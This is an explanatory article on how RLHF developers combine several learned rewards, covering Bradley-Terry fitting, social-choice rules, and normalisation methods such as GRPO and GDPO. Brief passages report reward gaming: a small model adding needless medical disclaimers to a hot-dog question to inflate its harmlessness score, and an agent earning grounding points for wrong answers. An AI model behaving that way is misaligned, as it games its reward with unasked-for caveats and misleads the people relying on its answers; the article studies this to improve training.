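# Whether to add up rewards learned from human preferences

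## How rewards are learned from preferences, and what adding them does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer with a number, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually want more than one quality in an answer, so they often use several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, or one for each group of users. But the training step needs a single number. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard algorithms for this step back to one objective, the expected value of a single reward per output. Developers therefore have to combine their scores. They commonly add them up, and researchers disagree about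 when this is sound.

### From comparisons to a score

Writing an ideal answer is hard, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single ideal answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that comparisons are collected because choosing the better of two answers is much easier. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advises the user to check a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The comparison records only that preference, not how much better the answer was or whether the user chose it for its accuracy or its caution.

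A reward model is a model trained on many such comparisons that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers with the choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

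$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that people choose the first response over the second. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2.2 gives 90%, 4.6 gives 99% and 6.9 gives 99.9%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the first response.

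Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which someone preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, 0.69 if it puts the two level, and 2.13 if it puts the preferred response 2 points behind, so training corrects the model most when it is confidently wrong. The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding any constant to all the rewards for a given prompt doesn't change it.

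### Training on the score

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. One could simply push it towards the highest reward. That tends to go badly, because the reward model learned from text much like the starting model's own, and its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

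$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence in this formula is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty at every token to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

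The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, take the old policy, multiply each response's probability by $e$ to the power of reward over penalty weight, and rescale. The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a version without calculus. For any policy $\pi$, the objective for a given prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$ itself. Dymetman points out that physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists were using the result in the 2000s, and that people working on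 language models largely rediscovered it.

Real training only approaches this optimum. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the formula assumes every probability can be chosen freely and optimisation succeeds completely, and neither is true of a finite network. The formula is still the best available guide to what a given reward pushes a policy towards.

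### What addition does to the policy

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, describe taking a weighted average of rewards as common practice. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write research reports, for example, adds scores for content, format, citations and use of the search tools, with weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is one exception. It describes one reward model for helpfulness, built from 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety, built from 106,000 prompts whose responses are labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belongs to one dataset or the other and gets only the matching reward, so the two rewards are never added.

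Where they do meet, the formula for the optimum shows what happens:

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1+r_2}{\beta}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1}{\beta}\Big)\cdot\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_2}{\beta}\Big).$$

Each reward multiplies a response's starting probability by its own factor, and adding the rewards multiplies the factors. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, built a method on this identity. They train one policy $\pi_i$ for each reward. For weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the optimum for the weighted sum of rewards is proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$. Their decoder therefore chooses each next token using a weighted product of the models' probabilities, and a user can change the weights without retraining. On a task with three equally weighted objectives, the method reached 12.8% more reward overall than merging the models' parameters.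 It fell behind a model trained directly on the weighted sum when the two objectives were harmlessness and humour, which is unsurprising because choosing token by token only approximates the exact product over whole responses. *DeRaDiff* (2026) derives the same expression for diffusion models, which many image generators use.

A large factor in this product can cancel a small one, because the factors have no upper limit. If one reward cuts a response's chances to a thousandth and another multiplies them by a thousand, the chances are unchanged. Multiplying probabilities is stricter, since none can exceed one and a single near-zero value therefore keeps the whole product near zero.

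How strongly the policy favours responses with higher total reward depends on $\beta$. If two responses were equally likely at the start and one has a total reward 1 higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta=1$, 148 times at $\beta=0.2$, and about 485 million times at $\beta=0.05$. The smaller values are realistic. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained with 0.2, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models. A gap of 1 may not mean the same thing on two different reward models, so these settings are only roughly comparable. Halpern and colleagues warn that because of this amplification, even a mistake in combining judgements that looks minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

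The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying both by the same positive factor does not change the optimal policy. Averaging two rewards is therefore equivalent to adding them with twice the penalty weight.

### Three responses, three rules

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and two rewards score each one. Assume for now that the rewards share a scale with a meaningful zero.

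| Response | First reward | Second reward | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The raw sum ranks responses by the total of their unadjusted rewards and picks A. The Nash product ranks them by the product of their rewards, measured from the zero point, and picks B. Maximin ranks them by their lowest reward and picks C. When the rewards represent how well off different people are, all three rules are social welfare functions, which turn a list of individual utilities into one number for ranking outcomes. The sum is then called the utilitarian rule.

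Training on the raw sum makes A more likely, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. If the three responses start out equally likely and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives A 70.5% of the time, B 25.9% and C 3.5%. With $\beta=0.2$, it gives A 99.3% of the time.

The reasons for adding the two columns depend on what the columns stand for, even though the arithmetic is always the same. The columns may be criterion rewards, which score one response on different properties. Response A is then very helpful but scores poorly for harmlessness, and someone has to judge how much helpfulness can make up for that. People trade off the qualities of a single thing all the time. Shi and colleagues represent a user's priorities as a list of weights, and the weighted sum is exactly right for a user who really has such priorities.

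The columns may instead be personal rewards, which are the scores that different people or groups give the same response. In that case, response A delights Ann and fails Ben. Adding the scores lets Ann's 10 make up for Ben's 1, although Ben gets no benefit from Ann's high score. Defending this requires a view about fairness and a reason to think that a point on Ann's scale is worth a point on Ben's. However, there is a long tradition of moral argument for adding up people's welfare. None of it carries over directly to adding helpfulness and harmlessness, because neither is a person's welfare.

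The personal case is easy to overlook because most developers never fit separate rewards for separate people. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. Fitting a single reward model to everybody's comparisons already combines Ann's preferences with Ben's, even if no one explicitly adds their rewards.

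### Two complaints against the raw sum

Maura-Rivero and colleagues state both of their complaints in terms of criteria. One is that high scores can make up for a very low one, which is how A comes out ahead of B. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give a sharper example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. The example compares each candidate with two decent reference responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. One candidate beats each reference 90% of the time. A rival beats the harmlessness reference 99% of the time but the helpfulness reference only 45% of the time, so its helpfulness is worse than decent. In Bradley–Terry rewards, the balanced candidate leads each reference by 2.2, while the rival leads by 4.6 on harmlessness and trails by 0.2 on helpfulness. Both totals are 4.4, so training on the raw sum does not favour the balanced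 candidate.

Practitioners report the same weakness. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents for dementia care, criticises *GDPO* (2026), a training method that rescales each reward separately before adding, because when safety is one of five rewards, a conversation with a safety violation can still get a positive total if it scores well enough on the other four. The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned points for grounding its answer even when the answer was wrong, and calls the linear sum a reward that "describes a good agent without requiring one". It also grants that the sum was easy to reason about and tune, and that it shaped behaviour better than a reward for correctness alone.

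The other complaint is that a gain on a score that is already good counts for as much as a gain on a bad one. Raising A from (10, 1) to (11, 1) adds as much to the total as raising it to (10, 2). Wang and colleagues also give an example with two responses, one that people prefer to the reference 99% of the time and one that they prefer 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by about 10. A reader would hardly notice the difference if the reference was already good, and the reward model probably cannot detect it reliably. A response preferred to the reference 91% of the time gets the same factor of 10 over one preferred 50% of the time.

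Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the plain sum of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, and found what may be a symptom of adding them. When asked about hot dog toppings, the model added that it was not a doctor and could not replace medical advice. They interpret this as the model inflating its harmlessness score. The evidence is only a handful of examples from a small model, and a faulty harmlessness reward could also produce such disclaimers under other rules for combining rewards.

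Defenders of the sum can reply to both complaints by changing the weights, but any fixed weights still trade one reward for the other at the same rate at every level. If the second reward counts double, the totals become 12, 13 and 12, so B wins. If it counts four times, C wins. But even with the second reward counted double, a response that scored (14, 0) would beat B, and for any fixed weights, a high enough first score makes up for the worst second score. This is fine if the person choosing the weights would accept the same rate at every level. If they care more about a point the lower the score, a weighted sum is the wrong formula, whatever the weights.

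The example also suggests a fix that keeps the addition. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the rewards picks B, just as the Nash product does. Maximin cannot be written this way, because it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, while any sum of increasing functions ranks (4, 9) higher. So the question is whether applying a non-linear function to each reward before adding is enough, or whether the sum itself must be replaced.

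## Finding out what the scores measure and putting them on one scale

In the table of responses A, B and C, both rewards were assumed to share a scale with a meaningful zero. But rewards learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero, and a point from one reward model may not equal a point from another. The sum, the Nash product and maximin each rely on a different part of this missing information, so anyone combining scores has to know what they measure before choosing a rule.

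### The zero is arbitrary

A reward model learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to its rewards therefore leaves the fit unchanged, and no amount of data can determine the zero point. Because $C(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, a reward of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

This does no harm to a raw sum. If two rewards carry offsets $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$, the factor by which training multiplies a response's starting probability becomes

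$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_1(r_1+C_1)+w_2(r_2+C_2)}{\beta}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_1C_1+w_2C_2}{\beta}\Big)\cdot\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_1r_1+w_2r_2}{\beta}\Big).$$

The term containing the offsets is the same for every response to the prompt, so the normalising constant $Z(x)$ absorbs it and the optimal policy does not change.

Suppose that a developer passes each reward through an increasing function $f$ before adding. The odds between two responses with rewards $a$ and $b$ then depend on $f(a)-f(b)$. For the offset not to matter, we need $f(a+c)-f(b+c)=f(a)-f(b)$ for all $a$, $b$ and $c$. Setting $b=0$ gives $f(a+c)-f(c)=f(a)-f(0)$. So the function $g(z)=f(z)-f(0)$ satisfies $g(a+c)=g(a)+g(c)$, and the only increasing functions with that property are straight lines. If $f$ is curved, the policy depends on the offset, which nobody measured. With the square root, for example, rewards of 4 and 1 end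 up 1 apart, but only 0.32 apart if both carry an offset of 20. Training would push much harder on one prompt than on another for no reason found in the data.

Wang and colleagues point out that rewards trained on labels for single responses differ from those trained on comparisons. If people mark each response as good or bad, the standard fit gives the log-odds that a response is good, so zero means even odds. The safety reward model for DeepSeek-R1 learned from responses labelled safe or unsafe, so a score of zero plausibly means even odds that a response is safe.

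### The unit measures agreement

Comparisons fix the unit of a Bradley–Terry reward, since a gap of 1 always means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. But the gap measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, which may not reflect how much they care about the difference.

Suppose two responses have true values $u_1$ and $u_2$ to a judge, who picks the first with probability $\sigma\big(k(u_1-u_2)\big)$, where $k$ measures how consistently the judge chooses. A reward model fitted to these choices learns $k\,u$, and more comparisons of the same kind can't separate $k$ from $u$. If Ann picks her favourite of two responses 99% of the time and Ben picks his 73% of the time, the learned rewards for the two responses differ by 4.6 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Ben may care less than Ann, or he may have read faster or had a harder question.

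The same thing happens with criteria. Suppose 99.9% of judges prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, but only 60% prefer a reply with the right dose of a drug to one with the wrong dose, because many don't notice the error. The gaps are 6.9 and 0.4, so in a raw sum avoiding the spelling mistake counts for 17 times as much as avoiding the wrong dose. When all judges agree, no finite gap fits best, so the size of the gap depends on incidental matters such as when training stopped.

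### What each rule needs to know

Economists have long argued over whether anyone can compare one person's welfare with another's. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn individual rankings into a social ranking while meeting four mild-looking conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options using only people's views of those two, a condition called independence. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework so that a rule could use numerical utilities. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that one then lists the changes to the numbers that carry no information and requires that they leave the social ranking unchanged. For instance, if the zero point on Ann's utility scale is arbitrary, adding 5 to all her utilities must not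 change the social ranking.

Sen found that numerical utilities alone don't avoid Arrow's result. Ann's utilities can show that she gains more from moving from C to B than from B to A, but this comparison involves three options, and independence allows only two at a time. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way out of Arrow's result is to allow richer information, including comparisons between people.

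The comparisons one allows largely determine the rule. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that if everyone's utilities share a unit but each person's zero can be set independently, the sum is the only rule that satisfies independence, ranks an option higher when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and treats people interchangeably. To illustrate the idea of the proof with our example, we can compare A, which is (10, 1), with an imaginary response (7, 4). Since each zero can be moved independently, we can subtract 7 from each response's first reward and 1 from its second, which gives (3, 0) and (0, 3). These differ only in who gets the 3, so the rule must rank them equally. B is (7, 3), which is worse than (7, 4) for one person and no better for the other, so the rule must rank A above B.

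Fixing the zeros but letting each reward's unit change separately reverses the ranking of A and B. Dividing the first rewards by 7 and the second by 2.1 turns B into (1, 1.43) and an imaginary response (10, 2.1) into (1.43, 1), so the rule must rank these two equally. A is worse than (10, 2.1), so B ranks above A, as it does under the Nash product. *Nash social welfare orderings* characterises the rankings that stay the same under such changes of unit, including where some utilities are negative. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that the zeros must be fixed, since a zero that everyone shares but that can move is no better than having no comparisons at all.

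Maximin only requires knowing who is worse off than whom, so gaps and ratios between utilities don't have to be comparable across people. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next-lowest utility, using only comparisons of utility levels. They also assume that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the result, and they explicitly exclude the opposite rule, which always favours the best-off.

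Here is what each rule picks after various changes to the scores of A, B and C:

| Change | Sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Add 20 to every score | A | **A** | C |
| Add 10 to the second reward only | A | **A** | **A** |
| Multiply the second reward by 10 | **C** | B | **A** |
| Take the square root of every score | **B** | B | C |

Adding 20 to every score raises A's product to 630 and B's to 621, so A overtakes B. Adding 10 to the second reward makes the lowest scores 10, 7 and 4, so the maximin choice changes from C to A. Multiplying the second reward by 10 gives totals of 20, 37 and 44, so the highest total moves from A to C. This also multiplies every product by 10, which leaves their order unchanged.

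Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero for each reward and each prompt, which is the case in which the theorem leads to the sum. If the units are comparable, this is a serious argument for adding raw rewards. It is a fairly good argument even when the rewards represent criteria. Nobody would insist on treating helpfulness and harmlessness alike, since they are not interchangeable, but Roberts notes that without that condition the rule is a weighted sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers also recognize a drawback, which is that utilitarianism ignores how utility is distributed. They trace this to the same arbitrary zeros, because without a common zero nobody can tell who is badly off. Someone who wants B or C must therefore find a zero somewhere else.

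A common zero and unit may still not be enough for a curved function. Suppose that a rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally, and that shifting or rescaling everyone's utilities together doesn't change its rankings. Then, as Roberts shows, it must also rank (10, 10) equally with (9, 12) and with (6, 18), so it can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Avoiding this requires a fixed zero, and many curves need a fixed unit as well. One example is $\log(1+r)$, where the 1 keeps the logarithm defined when the reward is zero. Adding these logarithms picks B in our example, but if we divide every score by 100, it picks A. This is because the curve is nearly straight close to zero, so adding the logarithms of small scores is almost the same as adding the scores themselves.

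### Working with incomplete comparisons

Roberts distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from comparisons that are meaningful but missing. In the second case, partial knowledge and estimates are possible. In one of Sen's examples, we don't need an exact scale to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

Sen's cautious method ranks two options only if every plausible exchange rate puts them in the same order. Suppose that a point for Ben is worth between half a point and two points for Ann. B has a higher total than C at every rate below 3, so C is ruled out. A beats B only at rates below 1.5, so the method doesn't rank A against B. A developer can use this method with two reward models to test how much the decision depends on the exact rate.

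The bolder method estimates the missing units from the other options. The Borda rule gives each person's worst option 0 points, the next 1 and so on, and adds the points. In our example, A, B and C all get 2. Suppose we add a response D with scores (6, 0), which is worse than B on both rewards. A and B rise to 4 points, but C rises only to 3. Nobody changed their mind about C, but adding D changed the estimated strength of people's preferences. The Borda rule therefore violates independence, as does every method that takes its unit from the sample.

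In machine learning, the usual way to set the zero point is to choose a reference response $y^{\text{ref}}$ and subtract its reward, giving $r(x,y)-r(x,y^{\text{ref}})$. The offset $C(x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. The result is the log-odds that people prefer the response to the reference, so zero means as good as the reference. The reference must still be chosen, and the choice is important for log-sigmoid methods. Even after this subtraction, the Nash product makes sense only for responses that score above the reference on every reward. Otherwise a response at (−2, −3), with a product of 6, would beat one at (2, 2), with a product of 4.

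Centring also leaves each reward's unit unchanged. To put rewards in a common unit, developers divide each one by its standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean. They can calculate the standard deviation from a fixed collection of responses, the current training batch, or the responses to a single prompt. If they use the responses to a single prompt, it matters a great deal whether they divide before or after adding the rewards.

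### Normalising the total or each reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a total reward $R_j$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over that group of responses. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean removes $C(x)$ without any need for a reference response.

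*GDPO*, from NVIDIA, examines what happens when $R_j$ is a sum. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives the same advantages. Training therefore favors the better response equally strongly whether it passed one or both.

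GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group, takes the weighted sum, and then rescales all advantages across the batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that rescaling, if two responses have totals of 0 and 2, each of the two rewards contributes −0.71 to the first response and +0.71 to the second, giving advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. If the totals are 0 and 1, the responses score the same on one reward, which therefore contributes nothing, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71.

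However, one of the paper's claims goes too far. In its example, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each response has a total of 1. The paper states that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. But the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add to zero.

GRPO orders the responses to one prompt by their raw total, but discards how large the gaps between them are relative to those on other prompts. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, object that GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with different rewards but the same total. Anyone who chose to add the rewards has already accepted treating such responses as equal. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, make the trade-off explicit. If the chosen weights $w_k$ are meant for the raw rewards, adding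 before normalising keeps them, while normalising first replaces them with $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$.

### The sample sets the weights

That replacement can change which response wins. Among A, B and C, the standard deviation is 3 for the first reward and 1.53 for the second. Normalising each reward before adding makes a point on the second worth 1.96 points on the first, so B wins. If the model also happens to write D, which scores (6, 0) and which nobody would choose over B, the standard deviations become 2.5 and 1.83. A point on the second reward is then worth only 1.37 points on the first, and A wins.

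Standardising removes the nuisance factor $k$, the consistency of the judges, because the standard deviation of $k\,u$ is $k$ times that of $u$. But it also removes any information about importance in the spread of $u$. If Ann finds some responses wonderful and others dreadful while Ben barely minds which one he gets, standardising stretches Ben's differences until they count for as much as Ann's. One can defend this as giving everybody an equal say, but that is a moral judgement. A developer who adds a normalising step to stabilise training may not notice having made it.

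The distortion is small for pass-or-fail rewards but can be larger for continuous ones. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward in a group of four responses is always 0.50 or 0.58, unless all four score the same and the reward has no effect. In their experiments, a reward for length varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that passed an accuracy check. When all four responses in a group passed, GDPO scaled these small differences up as if they were large, while the reward for correct format was constant and had no influence.

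The weights also change during training. As a model learns to satisfy a criterion, its scores on that criterion bunch together and each point counts for more, until the scores are all identical and the criterion has no effect. A developer who wants stable weights can measure each reward's spread once, on responses from the starting model, and use those figures throughout training. The result is an ordinary weighted sum with weights that anyone can read and dispute.

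Even when the weights are known, they may not have the expected effect. *GDPO* reports experiments on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and a smaller model trained with either GRPO or GDPO reached the full score for length within about 100 steps.

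### Tests of the order

The clearest reason to normalise rewards before adding them is that they can be on different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems without using the correct answers. One reward, between 0 and 1, measured the share of the model's other attempts that reached the same answer. The other measured how confident the model was in its words, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the training updates, and accuracy on test problems fell. Normalising each reward first fixed this, but the rewards were still flawed, and the model degenerated around step 240 unless the updates were further constrained.

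The experiments in *GDPO* compare the two orders more directly. In one, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They averaged five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, and 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. The gains from GDPO were smaller for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in correct format.

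They also tried keeping GRPO but not dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 2 then give twice the signal of totals of 0 and 1, as they should. The model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. This is probably due to the difference in scale again, since a reward with a range of 6 can outweigh one with a range of 1, although the paper attributes the failure to unstable training.

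In the maths experiments both rewards were 0 or 1, so scale was not an issue. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 23.1% and exceeded the length limit on 10.8% of its answers. With GDPO it solved 29.4% and exceeded the limit on 6.5%. GRPO's correctness reward started to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. With larger models, GDPO was ahead by 2 to 3 points on AIME, but GRPO was ahead by less than a point on some other benchmarks. In a coding experiment with three rewards, pass rates were about the same under both methods, and GDPO mainly reduced the number of overlong answers and programs that crashed.

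Ye and colleagues at Apple found a much larger effect when they trained a model to describe images. Their three rewards scored a caption's accuracy, its coverage of a reference caption, and its language, all on continuous scales and with equal weights. On a benchmark for correctness and completeness, the untrained model scored 43.3. Training raised this to 52.0 when they normalised each reward before adding, and lowered it to 38.0 when they added the rewards before normalising. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. They give one figure per setting, with no spread across runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, training on the sum made the model worse than it was before training, which suggests that the order matters.

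### Rewards that overlap

Suppose a developer adds the scores of two reward models that measure almost the same thing. If each model has a weight of 1, the quality they share gets a weight of nearly 2, even after the scores are normalised.

Olaleye and colleagues describe the double counting with the correlation matrix $\Sigma$ of the rewards. One can re-express the normalised rewards as uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. A sum that gives the rewards weights $w$ gives these components weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$. In one of their experiments with four rewards, the terms for pairs of different rewards accounted for 57% of the variance of the sum. Their remedy, whitening, multiplies the vector of normalised rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before adding, so that the chosen weights apply to the components. They note that this is right only if the developer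 meant the weights for the components. If the developer meant them for the rewards themselves, the original sum needs no correction.

Whitening can also turn a reward against itself. With two rewards weighted $a>b>0$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the second one ends up with a negative weight whenever

$$\rho>\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the normalised rewards become 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalises the model for satisfying the second criterion.

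They saw this happen when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The format reward counted only when the answer was correct, which made it nearly identical to the accuracy reward. With whitening, the average format reward fell from 0.67 early in training to 0.13 at the end while accuracy kept rising, because the model had learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. With GDPO, both rewards rose.

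Their main tests were on tool calling, with the same model and 500 training steps. The training score is the average weighted reward over the whole run. Its maximum depends on the number of rewards, so scores are comparable only within a row. Held-out accuracy is measured on prompts that the model did not train on.

| Rewards | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Training score, 7 runs | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
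| Two | Held-out accuracy | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | Training score, 7 runs | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| Three | Held-out accuracy | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | Training score, 3 runs | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| Four | Held-out accuracy, 2 runs | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, whitening beat GDPO on the training score in all ten paired runs, but it never had the highest held-out accuracy. The whitened method also normalises across the whole batch instead of within each prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening. Batch-wide normalisation favours responses to easy prompts. With rewards learned from comparisons, it would also reintroduce the arbitrary offset $C(x)$, because offsets that differ between prompts no longer cancel.

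The table is also a useful check on GDPO from outside NVIDIA. With three rewards, GDPO clearly beat GRPO on held-out accuracy, and GRPO's results varied a lot from run to run. With two and four rewards, the methods were about level. Normalising first looks like a sensible default when rewards have very different scales, but it does not guarantee a better model. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend whitening, their own method, as a way to raise held-out accuracy. They advise merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

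## Applying a non-linear function to each reward before adding

Normalising a reward changes its weight in the sum, but an extra point still counts the same whether the response is very bad or excellent. Applying a non-linear function to each reward before adding makes the value of a point depend on how good the response already is. Two papers from Google researchers propose such functions. Wang and colleagues derive theirs from a definition of what training should achieve, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues take theirs from economists' models of consumption. The papers are not fully independent, because they share an author, Chirag Nagpal, and a dataset, Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

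### Deriving the log-sigmoid transformation

Suppose that every response is either good or not, and let $P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ be the probability that someone judges response $y$ to be good. An ideal filter would take the starting policy's responses and keep only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, each response would then have a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Wang and colleagues take this as their target and add an exponent that sets how strongly training favours good responses:

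$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

When a developer trains on a score $u$ with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(u/\beta)$. This policy equals the target if $u=\log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$.

What remains is to get $P(\text{good})$ from the reward model. Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that as $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, so the score to train on is

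$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The arbitrary offset $C(x)$ cancels, so the curve always bends at the same quality of response. But the derivation assumes that the goal is a response above some quality threshold, so a developer who wants the best possible response has no reason to accept this $u$.

The slope of the curve is $1-P(\text{good})$. An extra point of reward adds about 0.9 to the score of a response that beats the reference 10% of the time, 0.5 if the response is level with the reference, and 0.01 if it already wins 99% of the time. The curve is nearly a straight line with slope 1 far below the reference, and flattens towards zero above it. At $\beta=1$, raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its odds by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed reward. Raising the win rate from 50% to 91% also multiplies the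 odds by 10 under the raw reward, and by 1.8 under the transformed reward.

With several criteria, the goal becomes a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements on different criteria are independent for any given response, the probability of passing them all is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y_i^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

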